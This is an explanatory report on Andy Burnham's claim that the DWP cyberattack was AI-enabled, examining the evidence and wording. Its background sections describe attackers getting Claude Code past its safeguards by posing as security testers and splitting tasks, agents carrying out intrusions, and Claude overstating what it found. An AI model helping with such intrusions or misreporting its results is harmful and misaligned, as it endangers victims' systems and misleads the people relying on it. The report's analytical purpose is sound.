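# Andy Burnham's testimony that AI enabled the cyberattack on the Department for Work and Pensions

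## What happened to the DWP's systems?

The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) is the UK government department that pays the state pension and most working-age benefits. In the last week of November 2026, it detected an attempt to break into its computer systems and shut down many of the online services people use to claim and manage their payments. On Monday 30 November, the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, told a committee of MPs that the incident was "an AI-enabled attack". In the first week of December, investigators were still working and some of the services were still down.

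The DWP serves around 20 million claimants and customers, according to Parallel Parliament's *Department for Work and Pensions*, and spends more than any other British department (Martin, 2026, *Cyberattack on British government was AI-enabled, Prime Minister says*). A pensioner whose money arrives automatically may seldom log in to its websites, but claimants of Universal Credit, the main benefit for people who are out of work or on low pay, deal with the department largely through an online account. They use the account's "journal" to report changes in their lives and exchange messages with staff. The Independent puts the number of Universal Credit claimants at 8.4 million, a figure repeated in Inquisitr's *DWP confirms cyber attack as Universal Credit portal stays down* (2026).

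The Liaison Committee questions the Prime Minister. Its members are the chairs of the House of Commons select committees, the cross-party groups of MPs that scrutinise government departments, and Dame Meg Hillier chairs it. Burnham first appeared before the committee on 30 November, and Liaison Committee's *Oral evidence* (2026) is the official transcript of that session.

The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) and the Government Cyber Coordination Centre joined the DWP's investigation. The NCSC is the government's technical authority on cyber security and helps organisations deal with serious attacks. The Government Cyber Coordination Centre coordinates the response to incidents in government departments. Departments must have plans ready to notify the relevant bodies, as the minister Ian Murray explained in a December 2025 answer reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Cybersecurity* (2025).

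The AI Security Institute tests advanced AI models and advises ministers on their risks. The DWP did not name it among the bodies investigating the attack. Its connection to the case is a letter about the pace of AI development, which Burnham received the day before he met the committee.

### When the attack began

Four published accounts put the start of the incident on Thursday 26 November. ABC News' *UK's biggest-spending government department hit by a cyberattack* (2026), an Associated Press story from Saturday 28 November, says the attack was first detected on Thursday night, and Inquisitr gave the same time later that Saturday. ThreatRoundup's *DWP Confirms It Was a Cyber-Attack as the Benefits Portal Stays Dark* (2026), which summarises a Guardian report, says the public portal went down on Thursday after the department noticed "unusual activity". Citizens Advice's guidance for claimants,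 *If you’ve been affected by the DWP cyber attack*, also gives the date as 26 November.

Faisal (2026), in *UK PM Confirms DWP Cyberattack Was AI-Enabled as AI Attacks Surge*, put detection a day earlier, reporting that the department spotted suspicious activity on Wednesday evening and took systems offline on Thursday.

Hillier asked Burnham about the attack "on Friday", which was 27 November. Bot Mutiny's *DWP Cyber-Attack Enabled by AI, PM Burnham Says* (2026), drawing on a later Guardian report, gives that Friday as the day the systems went offline. Lilian Greenwood, answering for the department on 3 December, also wrote of "the cyber incident on Friday" in UK Parliament's *Department for Work and Pensions* (2026), but she may have been repeating the date from the MP's question.

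Thursday evening is the best supported time for detection. The Associated Press reported it within two days, and several other accounts agree. The DWP took services offline between then and 8.11 on Friday morning, when it announced that it had already done so. The Guardian's first account and Martin's both point to a Thursday shutdown. A shutdown late on Thursday would also explain why so many people say Friday, which was the first working day of the outage and the day the department made it public. Of these writers, only Faisal points to Wednesday, and he may have dated a Thursday-night detection and a Friday announcement a day too early.

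### From "incident" to "attack"

In the first public notice, *Temporary disruption to some DWP online services*, DWP (2026) said it had acted "as a precaution after we identified a cyber incident affecting our systems". It promised that regular benefit and pension payments would go out as normal, and reminded people that it would never message them to ask for bank details. It did not say when the services would return or whether anyone had taken data. Less than two hours later, *DWP cyber attack* (Kelly, 2026) reported that users could not reach the main online services for pensions, Universal Credit and applications for Personal Independence Payment (PIP), a benefit for people with a long-term illness or disability.

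ThreatRoundup, citing the Guardian, reported that the department's internal systems came back on Friday so that staff could work again, but the public portal stayed down. Downing Street said the same day that it had no evidence of a "malicious actor" targeting other departments.

On Saturday 28 November the DWP confirmed that the "cyber incident" was a deliberate attack, ruling out a technical failure. Its statement, quoted by the Associated Press, described "an attempt to gain unauthorized access to our systems". Pat McFadden, the Work and Pensions Secretary, called the attack serious and declined to say more about the cause. No group had claimed responsibility. By Sunday the services were in their third day offline, and the Education Secretary, Lucy Powell, told Sky News that attacks on government departments could become "potentially more frequent", according to The News International's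 2026 article *UK senior minister warns of risk of more cyber-attacks amid DWP hack*.

On Monday Burnham appeared before the Liaison Committee and McFadden made a statement to the Commons. Burnham said he had ordered an urgent investigation into the cause. The government had not named a suspect when Martin wrote the next day.

### The intrusion and the outage

When attackers tried to get into the DWP's systems, the department shut the systems down, which locked claimants out. Burnham told the committee that officials had followed a "well-rehearsed plan". He said the shutdown might look like a failure but was evidence that the plan had worked, because it protected people's personal data.

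In the first hours of an intrusion, a department seldom knows which systems an attacker has reached. Disconnecting systems can cut off access the attacker is still using, but some of those systems may turn out to be untouched. The size of the outage, which affected millions of people, is therefore a poor guide to how far the attackers got. It mostly reflects how cautious the department was and how many services it thought might be exposed. Burnham also had a strong incentive to present the shutdown as a success, and no outside body had yet reviewed the decision.

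The department has disclosed very little about the attack. "Attempt" is ambiguous, since an attempt to gain access may fail at the login page or succeed for several hours before anyone notices. At the end of the first weekend, ThreatRoundup listed the open questions: whether the attackers had got in, how, and who they were. Some newspapers were already writing of a "breach", a stronger claim than the DWP had made.

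### Personal data

The DWP said that "at present, there is no evidence of customer data loss", as quoted in Bot Mutiny. Burnham, the Prime Minister, told the committee that "there is no evidence at this point that personal data has been taken". A minute or two later, when Hillier asked what advice he had for claimants, he went a little further and said that "we think" people's data "has been protected".

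These statements are weaker than an assurance that the data is safe. "At present" and "at this point" limit them to what the investigation had found in its first four days. "Loss" and "taken" most naturally refer to copying data out of the system, and an intruder can read records without copying them. The Associated Press paraphrased the department as having no evidence that personal details were "compromised", a broader word that would normally cover reading too. Martin reported that some of the affected systems held personal data and concluded that it was still unclear whether the attack had compromised any.

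An earlier attack on a British public body suggests how long such questions can stay open. In 2025 criminals broke into the systems of the Legal Aid Agency, which funds legal help for people who cannot afford it, and copied a large amount of personal data. The government first said the records dated from 2007 to May 2025. In October 2026 the justice minister Sarah Sackman corrected this in a statement to Parliament, *Legal Aid Agency Cyber-Security Incident* (Sackman, 2026). She said a small proportion of the records were older, mostly from the 1990s and 2000s, and the earliest verified record was from 1978. The two cases differ, because investigators at the Legal Aid Agency had established that data was stolen and were working out which data, while at the DWP they had not found a theft. But the correction is a reason to treat "no evidence" in the first week as a provisional finding.

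### What claimants lost

Citizens Advice lists nine affected benefits and pensions: Universal Credit; new style Jobseeker's Allowance and new style Employment and Support Allowance, for people who are out of work or too ill to work; the State Pension and Pension Credit; PIP, Disability Living Allowance and Attendance Allowance, which support disabled people; and Carer's Allowance. The outage also affected Tell Us Once, which lets bereaved families report a death to several parts of government at the same time. Burnham said people could not make a new claim or update an existing one through the portal.

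Payments already in the system, which Inquisitr put at about 2.5 million a day, continued. Yet some claimants reported missed or delayed payments, according to Bureau of AI's *UK DWP hack that locked benefits claimants out of online services*, a secondary summary that gives no numbers. Both accounts can be true because the government's assurance was about "regular" payments, which might not include payments to someone whose first claim was stuck or whose award depended on information they could no longer submit. Self-employed people on Universal Credit were especially at risk, since they must report their earnings every month and normally do so online.

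MPs were asking about both points by 1 December. In questions published by UK Parliament, Steve Darling, the Liberal Democrat spokesperson on work and pensions, asked how many payments of each type the DWP had missed each day since the attack, and Ann Davies of Plaid Cymru asked about the effect on self-employed people. The department answered both on 7 December. It gave Darling no figures, so the scale of the problem is unknown. It confirmed to Davies that self-employed claimants had been unable to submit their monthly earnings online. It had asked them to report at a jobcentre instead, or had a case manager call them, so that their payments could go out as usual.

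Meanwhile the DWP moved 600 civil servants onto its phone lines, and jobcentres stayed open. The department also said it would not sanction claimants (cut their benefit as a penalty) for failing to do something because of the attack. Peters (2026), in *Universal Credit is back online, but the DWP warns of more disruption*, reported a further assurance that nobody would lose money because of anything they could not do while the system was down.

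For Universal Credit, that promise looks fairly easy to keep, because claimants can ask the department to backdate a claim to the day they first tried to make it. Citizens Advice told people to try every day and write down when they tried. The promise is harder to keep for PIP, Disability Living Allowance and Attendance Allowance, because the rules do not allow backdating. People could still claim these by phone, but those who could not get through risked losing money for each day of delay. The charity advised these callers to note when they called and how long they waited.

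### The return of services

Universal Credit's online platform came back partially on Wednesday 2 December, six days after the attack. AIAIAI.FYI's *DWP restores universal credit online platform six days after AI-enabled cyber-attack* (2026) describes a phased recovery with intermittent access, so existing claimants could log in and use their journals again, but only when the site was working. New applicants could start a claim online, but Carter (2026) reported in *Universal Credit Website Back Online* that the DWP still could not verify their identities there.

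The pension and PIP services were still offline that day. Citizens Advice, in guidance it updated after Universal Credit began to return, warned that the other benefit and pension systems "might not be available straight away". Peters reported on 3 December that the department had not yet restored everything. The same day Greenwood told Parliament that the priority was to restore services as quickly as possible "when safe to do so", and that the DWP had not estimated what the incident had cost it.

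## What did Burnham say AI did in the attack?

Burnham said that AI tools had enabled the attack on the DWP, but he did not say what the tools did. The claim takes up two sentences of the Liaison Committee transcript, both in his answer to Dame Meg Hillier's first question. The second sentence is much stronger than the first.

### Burnham's first answer

Hillier asked Burnham whether he had any further information about the attack, without mentioning AI. He called the attack a serious incident and said McFadden would give more detail later that afternoon. He said investigators had worked through the weekend and that "the speed and nature of the activity we observed" as the attack came to light "does indicate that this was an attack enabled using AI tools".

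Officials inferred from the pace and character of the activity on the department's systems that AI tools were behind it. Burnham gave no figure for the speed, such as how many actions the intruder took in a minute, and did not compare it with an ordinary attack. The word "nature" is even vaguer, and could refer to the order in which the intruder tried things, the code they ran or the number of systems they approached at once.

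Burnham then said, "We were prepared for this scenario," and explained that officials had followed a rehearsed plan by taking services offline. Because he had just mentioned AI, "this scenario" sounds like an AI-enabled attack, but he may have meant any serious attack. Disconnecting systems is a normal response to intruders of any kind, and he described nothing in the plan specific to AI. He added that there was no evidence "at this point" of data theft, that regular payments were continuing and that staff were working to restore services.

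He then said he had ordered an urgent investigation to find out what had caused the incident, but added, "as I say, we are confirming that it was an AI-enabled attack".

Burnham first spoke of an indication that the attackers had used AI, and about a minute later he spoke of a confirmation. Nothing he said in between bears on whether they used it. Martin pointed out the change the next day, quoting both sentences as they appear in the transcript.

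Burnham may have meant only to put his earlier inference on the record. "As I say" suggests he thought he was repeating himself, and politicians often use "confirm" to mean "state officially". But most listeners would take "we are confirming" to mean that investigators had checked a suspicion and found it true, and he gave no sign that they had.

His wording on personal data changed in the same way between his first and second answers. The DWP was more guarded, saying in a public notice last updated the day before that investigators were still looking into "whether any information has been accessed or removed", according to *DWP and Canada AI-Enabled Cyber Attacks* (2026), a KBY Technologies news page that draws partly on reporting by The Register. This makes a slip of wording more likely than a deliberate escalation.

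Burnham confirmed the use of AI and ordered an investigation into the cause in the same sentence. The two are consistent, because investigators can be sure that an attacker used AI before they know how the attacker got in. For example, they might recover a script clearly written by an AI model while still searching for the point of entry. But confirming the use of AI requires some evidence beyond a first impression, and Burnham offered none.

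In three questions, the committee never asked Burnham how the government knew that AI had enabled the attack. Hillier's second question was about advice for claimants, and in it she called the incident "this very worrying AI attack", leaving out "enabled". Burnham answered without correcting her. Liam Byrne, another committee member, then asked how the country should improve its defences against AI-enabled attacks. In his reply, Burnham returned to the DWP only briefly, to mention a rise in AI-assisted attacks reported to the NCSC in November. A general rise makes it more plausible that any one attack involved AI, but it cannot show that this one did.

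### What the rest of the government said

The Prime Minister's Office published its own account, *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), at 3.14 that afternoon. It reported that Burnham said investigators had not finished their work, but that the attack's speed and nature "suggested" the use of AI tools. It did not use the word "confirm" in describing the attack.

Burnham had almost certainly given his answer by then, because the Russian state news agency RIA Novosti had published a story about his claim a minute earlier, РИА Новости's *Бернем* (2026). Downing Street therefore put out the weaker version after the Prime Minister had used the stronger one, most likely because officials wrote the release in advance. The release's sentence about the attack and Burnham's first sentence both mention the continuing investigations, then the speed and nature of the activity, then the AI tools.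 Both probably came from a line officials had prepared, and Burnham probably added "we are confirming" himself.

McFadden later told the Commons, "We believe that this was a deliberate and malicious attack enabled by AI tools," as quoted in Constantin's *UK PM Andy Burnham says AI tools enabled the DWP benefits hack* (2026). The word "believe" is weak evidence of doubt about AI's role, because it also applies to "deliberate", which the DWP had already confirmed on Saturday. Still, McFadden did not repeat the Prime Minister's confirmation.

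KBY Technologies wrote that McFadden "went further" than Burnham. McFadden did add the word "malicious", but he said less than Burnham about AI. The mistake is understandable, because KBY's article relied on a report in The Register that gave Burnham's point about speed and nature, and McFadden's "we believe" looks about as strong as that sentence alone.

The choice of verb would matter if investigators later found that AI had played no part. "Suggested" would still be accurate, since early signs can mislead. So would "does indicate", provided the government had seen something on the DWP's systems that looked like the work of AI. "We believe" would be accurate as long as ministers had honestly held that view at the time. "We are confirming that it was an AI-enabled attack" would be wrong, and Burnham would have to say so. The Ministerial Code, which sets the standards of conduct for members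 of the government, requires ministers to correct inadvertent errors to Parliament at the earliest opportunity.

If investigators instead found that AI had played a small part, all four wordings would probably still be true, because a criminal who asked a chatbot to tidy up one script has used an AI tool. The government could say it had been right, even though the public had imagined something far more dramatic.

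Canada's government also announced an intrusion into its own networks that day, saying the activity "appears to be the result of malicious cyber threat actors using AI ...". KBY Technologies judged this more careful than the British wording, which is true of Burnham's confirmation but hardly of the Downing Street release. The Canadian statement is also more informative because it mentions threat actors (the security industry's term for whoever is behind an attack) using the tools, while Burnham's phrase, "an attack enabled using AI tools", leaves out who used them.

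The DWP's notice does not mention AI, but the department last updated it on 29 November, the day before Burnham spoke, so the omission is weak evidence of disagreement inside the government.

### What Burnham left out

Burnham did not name the AI tools. The attacker might have used a commercial chatbot, a model that anyone can download and modify, or software built for breaking into computers. The type of tool would affect what the government could do next, because a company that runs a chatbot can search its records for the attacker's account and close it, but nobody can recall a model that the attacker has downloaded.

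Nor did he say at which stage the attackers used them. An attack on a large department usually involves several kinds of work:

- finding out which systems it runs and where they are weak
- getting in, perhaps with a stolen password or a flaw in the software
- moving from the first machine to more valuable ones
- copying or damaging what is there

AI could help with any of these. Burnham gave a slight hint by referring to activity that officials saw "when the attack became apparent", so they were judging what happened around the time of detection. If the attackers had also used AI weeks earlier, to choose a target or write a convincing email, the DWP's systems might hold no trace of it.

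Martin raised the question of who was in charge. Burnham did not explain whether AI had helped human hackers or an AI agent had carried out the attack itself. An AI agent is a system that takes a series of steps towards a goal, choosing and using tools with little human direction. At one extreme, a person plans the attack, asks a model for a piece of code and runs it. At the other, a person gives an agent the name of a target and leaves it to find a way in. "Tools" sounds closer to the first, but people use agents too, so the phrase covers both cases and everything between them.

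He also did not say who had reached the conclusion about AI. By "we" he could have meant the DWP's own security staff, the NCSC, the Government Cyber Coordination Centre or a private contractor. Martin reported that the government had not named the agency responsible. The source affects how reliable the claim is. The DWP's staff know what normal activity looks like on their own systems, while the NCSC can compare attacks on many organisations. An NCSC assessment that this attack resembled other known uses of AI would be stronger evidence than a first impression from the team fighting it.

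Burnham, McFadden and Downing Street also did not state how confident officials were that AI was involved. British intelligence analysts have a standard scale for this, on which "likely" means a probability of roughly 55 to 75 per cent and "almost certain" means about 95 per cent or more, but none of the three used a term from it in these statements. "Indicate", "suggest" and "believe" have no agreed numerical meaning, so an outsider cannot tell whether officials thought the probability was 60 per cent or 99 per cent.

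Burnham did not say who the attacker was. Byrne had spoken of AI giving "cyber-criminals and our adversaries" a new toolkit, but Burnham did not say whether either group was responsible. Constantin reported that McFadden declined to name anyone and said it would take time to establish who carried out the attack. The use of AI does little to narrow down the suspects, since criminals and foreign states can often use the same models.

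McFadden told MPs that too much detail could help future attackers. That is a fair reason to withhold the route the intruders took, and perhaps the tools they used, but not the name of the agency that made the assessment or how confident it was, since neither would help anyone carry out an attack.

### How the headlines put it

The accuracy of a headline depended partly on which of Burnham's two sentences the writer had followed. Martin's headline, that the attack "was AI-enabled, Prime Minister says", fairly reports the second sentence and attributes the claim to Burnham. RIA Novosti's headline, that someone carried out the attack with the help of AI tools, also attributes the claim to him. It omits the caution of his first sentence, but Burnham had also dropped that caution in his second.

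Some outlets made the claim with different strengths in the same article. The News International's *Andy Burnham unveils AI safety principles after confirming DWP cyberattack was AI-enabled* (2026) opens by saying that attackers "likely" used AI tools, while the line under the headline says that the speed and nature of the attack "suggested" it. "Likely" is a reasonable summary of the evidence, but Burnham did not use the word. The article also quotes him as calling the incident "an attack enabled by AI", but the transcript has "an attack enabled using AI tools". The misquotation is small, but it makes AI itself the thing that enabled the attack and loses the suggestion that somebody was using it.

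IBTimes UK's *DWP Cyber Attack Raises AI Threat Fears* (2026) says more cautiously in its summary that the attack "appeared to involve AI tools", but the line beneath its headline refers to "the AI-enabled attack" as an established fact.

Anadolu Ajansı, Turkey's state-run news agency, made Burnham's claim firmer in translation. The headline of its article, *İngiliz Başbakan Burnham, Çalışma Bakanlığı siber saldırısında yapay zeka kullanıldığını söyledi*, accurately reports that he said the attack involved AI. But the article quotes him as saying, in Turkish, that the speed and form of the incident "immediately showed" that this was an attack using AI tools. "Showed" is stronger than "does indicate", and "immediately" is not in the original. The translator seems to have turned Burnham's statement about when officials observed the activity into one about when they reached their conclusion.

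Faisal went furthest beyond the testimony. He wrote that the "speed and scale" of the attack pointed to AI, but Burnham had said "speed and nature", as Faisal himself quoted in the next sentence. Burnham gave no information about scale. Faisal also wrote that the attack "knocked" the benefits system offline, but the DWP had shut down its services as a precaution. He described the testimony as the first time the government had "formally attributed" a major attack on a state department to AI tools. KBY Technologies likewise called "attribution" the new element in the story. In cyber security, attribution means naming who was responsible, which McFadden had declined to do.

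Other writers supplied details that Burnham had left out. Constantin began by saying that AI tools "helped hackers hit" the benefits system. Human hackers may well be responsible, but Burnham had not said so. The Whip Line (2026), in *AI attacks on government are exploiting weaknesses that should have been eliminated*, shortened the description to "an AI cyber attack", much as Hillier had. The newsletter also claimed that the weaknesses used against the DWP were not new. The NCSC had recently said this about AI-assisted attacks in general, but Burnham did not say which weakness the attackers had used.

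By 2 December, AIAIAI.FYI had reported in a headline that Universal Credit had returned "six days after AI-enabled cyber-attack", without saying who had described the attack as AI-enabled.

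## What does "AI-enabled" mean, and can an attack's speed show it?

An attack can be called "AI-enabled" even if AI contributed very little. Companies and researchers have documented cases across most of the range of AI involvement, from help with an email to an agent acting alone.

### From chatbot to agent

At the low end, a person runs the attack and uses a chatbot to help with writing or programming. In February 2024 OpenAI, working with Microsoft, announced that it had closed accounts belonging to five groups linked to China, Iran, North Korea and Russia. The groups had used its models to translate documents, find errors in code and draft material for phishing, which means tricking people into giving away passwords or running harmful software. They could have done this without AI, though more slowly. The victim of such an attack would see a well-written email, followed by hacking at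 a human pace.

AI can also speed up the search for weaknesses. *Hackers Used Claude to Hunt for Secrets in 1.8 Million Android Apps* (Paganini, 2026) reports a case involving Anthropic's AI model. "Secrets" here are passwords and access keys that developers have left in an app's code. No team of people could read that many apps. Conventional software can scan them for anything that looks like a key, but it raises many false alarms, and a language model can help pick out the finds worth pursuing. The eventual victim can't see this search and sees only someone logging in with a valid key.

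Further along the range, an AI agent carries out most of an intrusion under human direction. The best-known example is described in Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025). In mid-September 2025 the company detected a group, which it judged to be sponsored by the Chinese state, using its programming agent Claude Code against about 30 organisations. The targets included technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed that a handful of the intrusions succeeded.

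The group's human operators chose the targets. They told Claude that they worked for security firms testing their clients' defences, and split the attack into small tasks that each looked legitimate on its own. Agents then explored the targets' networks, looked for flaws, wrote code to exploit them and sorted through stolen data. The operators stepped in at a few points to approve moving from exploring a network to breaking in, using stolen passwords and the final choice of data to take. In one example, agents spent two to six hours extracting and sorting the contents of a database, and a person spent five to 20 minutes reviewing the results.

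Anthropic estimated that AI had done 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work. At the peak of the attack, it made thousands of requests, at several operations per second. But Claude often overstated what it had found, claimed to have obtained passwords that did not work and presented publicly available information as an important discovery. The operators had to check its results, which Anthropic considered an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

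The estimate of 80 to 90 per cent is hard to assess because Anthropic did not explain what it counted as a unit of work. If it counted requests, an agent that sent thousands of them would be credited with most of the work even if people had made every difficult decision. The company named none of the targets and published no technical traces that other researchers could look for on their own networks. According to Ars Technica's *Researchers question Anthropic claim that AI-assisted attack was 90% autonomous* (2025), outside researchers were "much more measured" about the discovery's significance. MITRE, an American non-profit that catalogues attackers' methods, has an entry for the campaign, but the entry closely follows Anthropic's account and adds little independent support.

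Similar cases followed in 2026. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, and describes a change in Claude's role "from assistant to orchestrator". The cyber security news site CyberScoop highlighted a Russian-aligned espionage campaign against more than 20 organisations and a group of Chinese undergraduates producing exploits, code that takes advantage of software flaws. None of the hacking cases involved Fable or Mythos, Anthropic's most capable classes of model. The company chose the most notable and novel cases it had found, so they are a poor guide to what a typical attacker does.

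Guru, Moix and Klein (2026), in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, used a larger sample, 832 malicious Claude accounts that Anthropic had banned and knew enough about to assess, according to GovTech Review's *Anthropic study reports on AI use in cyber attacks*. They compared the users' behaviour with MITRE's catalogue of techniques. Attackers were using AI in the later and more complex stages of their operations, and the attacks were becoming more autonomous. This makes the middle of the range more important than it was when most attackers wanted help with an email. But everyone in the sample had used AI, so the study cannot show how common AI use is among attackers in general.

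In the most extreme case, an AI agent acts alone. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reported that over the summer, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta had reached real-world systems outside the laboratory during security evaluations that people had set up. In most cases they got in by basic means, such as reusing exposed login details. If something similar had happened at the DWP, there might be no attacker in the usual sense. But McFadden's description of the attack as "deliberate and malicious" suggests that ministers thought a person was behind it.

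### The AI Security Institute's test

On 1 December, the day after Burnham's testimony, the AI Security Institute (AISI) announced that two OpenAI models had broken into its hardest cyber range, a simulated company network, without human help. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) compares the result with one from April, when Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the institute's simulated attack on a small, weakly defended network.

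The new range, Zero Energy, imitates the network of a company doing sensitive commercial research. AISI built it with the security firm SpecterOps, and the NCSC reviewed its design. Unlike AISI's earlier ranges, the range has no deliberately planted way in. Zorz (2026) explained in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* that each model started on a machine connected to the network, without a password for any of the company's systems. It had to gain control of the research division's Windows computers by recovering the scrambled form of an administrator's password. AISI gave the models this goal but no advice on how to reach it.

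Constantin (2026) reported in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra took a median of 15.4 hours and cost $168 per run, and its fastest run took five hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. GPT-6 Astra was slower, with a median of 42.6 hours and $429. The models formed hypotheses about the systems they faced, designed experiments to test those hypotheses and built or repaired their own tools. AISI had not seen this behaviour on its earlier ranges. Its chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that AISI had "expected this range to hold for a lot longer."

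Several conditions made the task easier than a real attack:

- AISI had switched off the safeguards that are meant to stop the models from helping with hacking.
- The network had automated protection on its computers, but no security staff or AI system was responding to the intrusion.
- AISI had disabled a set of Windows protections because they did not work well in the simulation.
- The software lacked security updates from September 2026 onwards.
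- A mistake in the set-up of a router let the models disguise their connections as coming from inside the network, so they could skip the step of breaking into its outward-facing machines.

The router mistake matters most for a comparison with the DWP, because it makes the test better evidence of what a model can do once inside a network than of whether it can break in. The test also had no defenders, whereas the DWP noticed its intruder and disconnected its systems. A model that takes 15 hours may be stopped before it finishes on a network that people are watching.

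Other features of the test make it hard to generalise from its results in either direction. Zero Energy was small and ran on the company's own machines, with no cloud services, real users or old systems. Zorz also reported that AISI thought a bigger budget, better supporting software or a person steering the agent could improve the models' performance. AISI did not measure how much the models could help a human attacker, though such help is probably what most people mean by "AI-enabled".

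The test shows that an AI agent could plausibly have carried out much of an intrusion like the one at the DWP, which would have been harder to argue at the start of the year, but it provides no evidence that one did. Constantin wrote that OpenAI had launched GPT-6.2 Astra two weeks before 2 December, so the model had been on sale for only about a week when the DWP detected the attack. The public version had its safeguards on, so an attacker would have had to get around them or use a different model.

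AISI, which is part of the government, tested GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November, more than two weeks before Burnham spoke. The officials who assessed the DWP attack may have known the result. That knowledge could have helped them recognise the work of an agent, but it could also have made them more likely to attribute other activity to one.

### Speed without AI

Burnham's argument began with the speed of the activity on the DWP's systems. Inferring AI use from speed is sound only if attacks that use AI are often fast and attacks that don't are seldom as fast. The first condition is well supported, but the second is much more doubtful. In *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), part of its annual review, the NCSC judges it "highly likely" that AI will increase the speed, scale and efficiency of hostile actors.

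Anthropic said the speed of the 2025 espionage campaign would have been, "for human hackers, simply impossible to match", as quoted by Fortune (2025). That is true of a person typing commands, but the relevant comparison is with a person using a program, since hackers have for decades written programs that work faster than they can type.

The Slammer worm of January 2003, a program that copied itself from one computer to another without anyone's help, is an extreme example. It exploited a flaw in Microsoft's database software that Microsoft had released a fix for six months earlier. A whole copy of the worm fitted into a single packet of data, and each infected computer sent copies to random internet addresses as fast as its connection allowed.

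David Moore, Vern Paxson and colleagues measured the Slammer worm's spread in *Inside the Slammer Worm* (2003). In the first minute, the number of infected computers doubled about every 8.5 seconds. After roughly three minutes, the worm was sending more than 55 million probes per second. It infected more than 90 per cent of vulnerable computers within ten minutes, and at least 75,000 in total. The resulting congestion contributed to cancelled flights and cash machine failures.

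In Slammer's early phase, an average infected computer sent about 4,000 probes a second. The agents in Anthropic's case peaked at "multiple operations per second". Slammer was therefore hundreds or thousands of times faster, and it contained no AI.

However, the worm only sent the same packet to one address after another, and didn't need to analyse what it found. Breaking into a large department usually takes a series of different steps, so someone defending Burnham's inference could reply that a worm is the wrong comparison.

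This is a reasonable objection, but ordinary programs can also carry out several steps. NotPetya, which spread from Ukraine to companies around the world in June 2017, collected passwords from the computers it infected and used them to get into others on the same network. Its programmers had decided in advance what it should do in each situation, and it moved through large companies far faster than a person could. Security testers and criminals can also use widely available tools that map a network, check it for known flaws and try thousands of passwords without AI.

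Raw speed is therefore weak evidence of AI. An attack's "speed" could also mean the time the intruder takes over work that normally needs thought, which is more informative. GPT-6.2 Astra's 15.4 hours on Zero Energy was extremely slow compared with a worm, but the model was investigating unfamiliar systems and inventing ways to attack them, which might take a human team much longer. If the DWP recorded thousands of login attempts in a minute, an ordinary script would explain them. A script would be a poor explanation, and AI a good one, if the DWP saw an intruder work out how an unusual internal system functioned and find a way past its controls within a few minutes.

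Anthropic also drew a conclusion from speed, writing that the tempo of the 2025 campaign "proves the use of an autonomous model rather than interactive assistance". The company already knew that the attackers were using Claude, because the requests had reached its own servers. It only had to decide whether a person was typing each request or a program was sending them. Several requests per second is good evidence of a program, though "proves" is a strong word. The DWP had the harder task of working out whether AI was involved at all, and could see only the activity on its own systems.

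The activity the DWP could see may not have looked unusual. According to Anthropic, the agents in the 2025 campaign relied overwhelmingly on open-source tools made for security testing, such as network scanners and password crackers. A scanner sends much the same traffic whether a person or an AI agent starts it. The difference would show mainly in which step the attacker took next and how long it took to begin.

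A slow attack may involve AI too. Attackers often spread their activity over days or weeks to avoid triggering alerts, and they can tell an AI agent to do the same.

### Other signs of AI

The "nature" of the activity, Burnham's other ground, could cover better evidence than speed. Investigators have several signs to look for.

Fast activity that keeps adjusting to what it finds is probably the best sign of AI that a victim could get from its own records. A script usually stops or repeats itself when it meets an error that its author did not foresee. A person reads the error and tries something else, but needs time. An AI agent can change its approach within seconds and continue without a break.

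It still isn't proof. A good programmer can prepare a script for many kinds of error, and a large team can work around the clock in shifts. Investigators also need detailed records of each step, which a department may not keep for all its systems. If the victim cuts the attack off, as the DWP did, they may have only a short stretch of activity to study.

An agent's mistakes could also point to AI use. Claude tended to claim it had passwords that did not work, so one possible sign is attempts to log in to accounts that have never existed, under names that would sound plausible in that organisation. This would be a weak sign by itself, because people who guess passwords also do this, using lists of common names.

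The attacker's code may also contain evidence of AI use. Language models tend to write tidy code with a comment explaining each step, and careless attackers sometimes leave in a sentence that the model addressed to them. Tidy comments were a moderately useful clue when few programmers used AI, but by late 2026 much ordinary software contained code written by models, so an attacker might use an AI-written tool without knowing it. Attackers can also delete such comments, or add them to mislead investigators. Even conclusive evidence of this kind would show only that AI had helped to write a program, perhaps months before the attack.

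Code that, while running, contacts an AI model is much stronger evidence. In July 2025 Ukraine's computer emergency response team reported malware called LameHug, which sent written instructions to a language model over the internet and ran the commands that came back. Investigators who find such code can read the instructions, often identify the model, and be confident that AI played a part in the attack itself, though they may not know how large a part. An attacker who runs an AI agent on his own computer and sends only commands to the victim's system leaves no such code behind.

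The best evidence would usually come from an AI company's records. A company that hosts a model can see what a user asked for, what the model replied and when. If the records showed an account using the model to work on the DWP's systems at the times the department recorded the intrusion, there would be little doubt that AI was used, and investigators could also see how much a person had done. They might learn as much from the attacker's computer if they could seize it.

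These records have gaps. Anthropic acknowledged that it could see only how people used Claude, and no company can see what people do with a model they download and run on their own machines. Finding the right account also takes time. Anthropic spent ten days working out the extent of the 2025 campaign after detecting it, while Burnham spoke four days after the DWP detected its attack. An AI company could have found the account sooner and told the government privately, but Burnham cited what officials had observed during the attack and didn't mention any such records.

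### A worked example

The following example uses hypothetical numbers to show why attacks without AI matter. None of the numbers is an estimate for real attacks or for the DWP.

Suppose investigators look back at 1,000 serious attacks on large organisations. In 400 of them an AI agent carried out most of the attack, and in the other 600 nobody used AI. Before learning anything about a particular attack, an investigator should put the chance that an agent carried it out at 40 per cent.

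Suppose that 80 per cent of the attacks by agents, or 320, are strikingly fast, and the investigator learns that the attack in question was too. The chance that an agent carried it out is 320 divided by the total number of strikingly fast attacks, which depends on how many of the 600 attacks without AI were also that fast.

| Share of attacks without AI that are equally fast | Fast attacks by agents | Fast attacks without AI | Chance that a fast attack used AI |
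|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 320 | 300 | 52% |
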